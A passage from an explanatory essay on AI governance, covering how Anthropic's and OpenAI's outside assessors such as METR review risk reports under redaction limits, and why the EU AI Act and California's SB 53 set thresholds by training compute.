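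Meeting the threshold also requires less of Anthropic than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy lists plans, such as keeping comprehensive records of AI development and using AI to search them for security threats. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It argues that if careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but weaker consequences also make it easier for a company to admit that it has met a threshold.

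### Who checks the company's verdict

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on a risk report. The policy requires outside review if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also require a review, either public or private. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They can state their disagreements in a public review, but unlike the FDA in the case of IDx-DR, they cannot overrule the decision.

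METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic. For its assessment of the pace of progress, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to do the same with evaluators from several organizations.

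METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their own work, which is a real risk if faster progress is the danger. Still, readers of the assessment had to trust METR, much as readers of Google's breast cancer study had to trust Google. METR is a better party to trust because it does not sell the product, and it could say that redactions had affected the evidence.

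Some reviewers also get less access. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it had standard API access and some information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) each work inside the company on an agreed range of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor may also see a problem outside its agreed range and have no mandate to pursue it.

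These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew them. An assessor that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be tactful. METR's reviews suggest this pressure has not silenced it. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the February report and thought the August one understated the acceleration.

### Why some laws count computing power instead

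Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models could write rules that apply only when a model is found to match human experts, but they would then face the same disputes over whether a model has reached that level. The European Union and California instead chose the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which developers can calculate.

A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

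Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

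A developer can estimate the number before training begins, so it knows which rules will apply. Nobody has to choose a comparison group or decide whether a test was fair, and a developer can't avoid the rules by having its model do badly on an exam.

The number of training operations does not measure a model's ability. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be matched about two years later by one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>, which would not be above either threshold. The number also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions after training. With the same training, the preview of o3 did better on the first ARC-AGI test when it used more computing power per puzzle. A small model built only for biology might also be more dangerous than a much larger one that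 writes advertisements. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill that focused on the largest and most expensive models.

The EU law allows for some of these cases. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk category after considering its abilities and number of users, among other things, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. Ability is still open to argument under these exceptions, but only for a few models, and which side has to make the case depends on whether the model is above or below the threshold.

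Computing power also determines only who has to follow the rules. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in a framework how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but it sets the thresholds itself. California can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to write thresholds that are vague or hard to reach.
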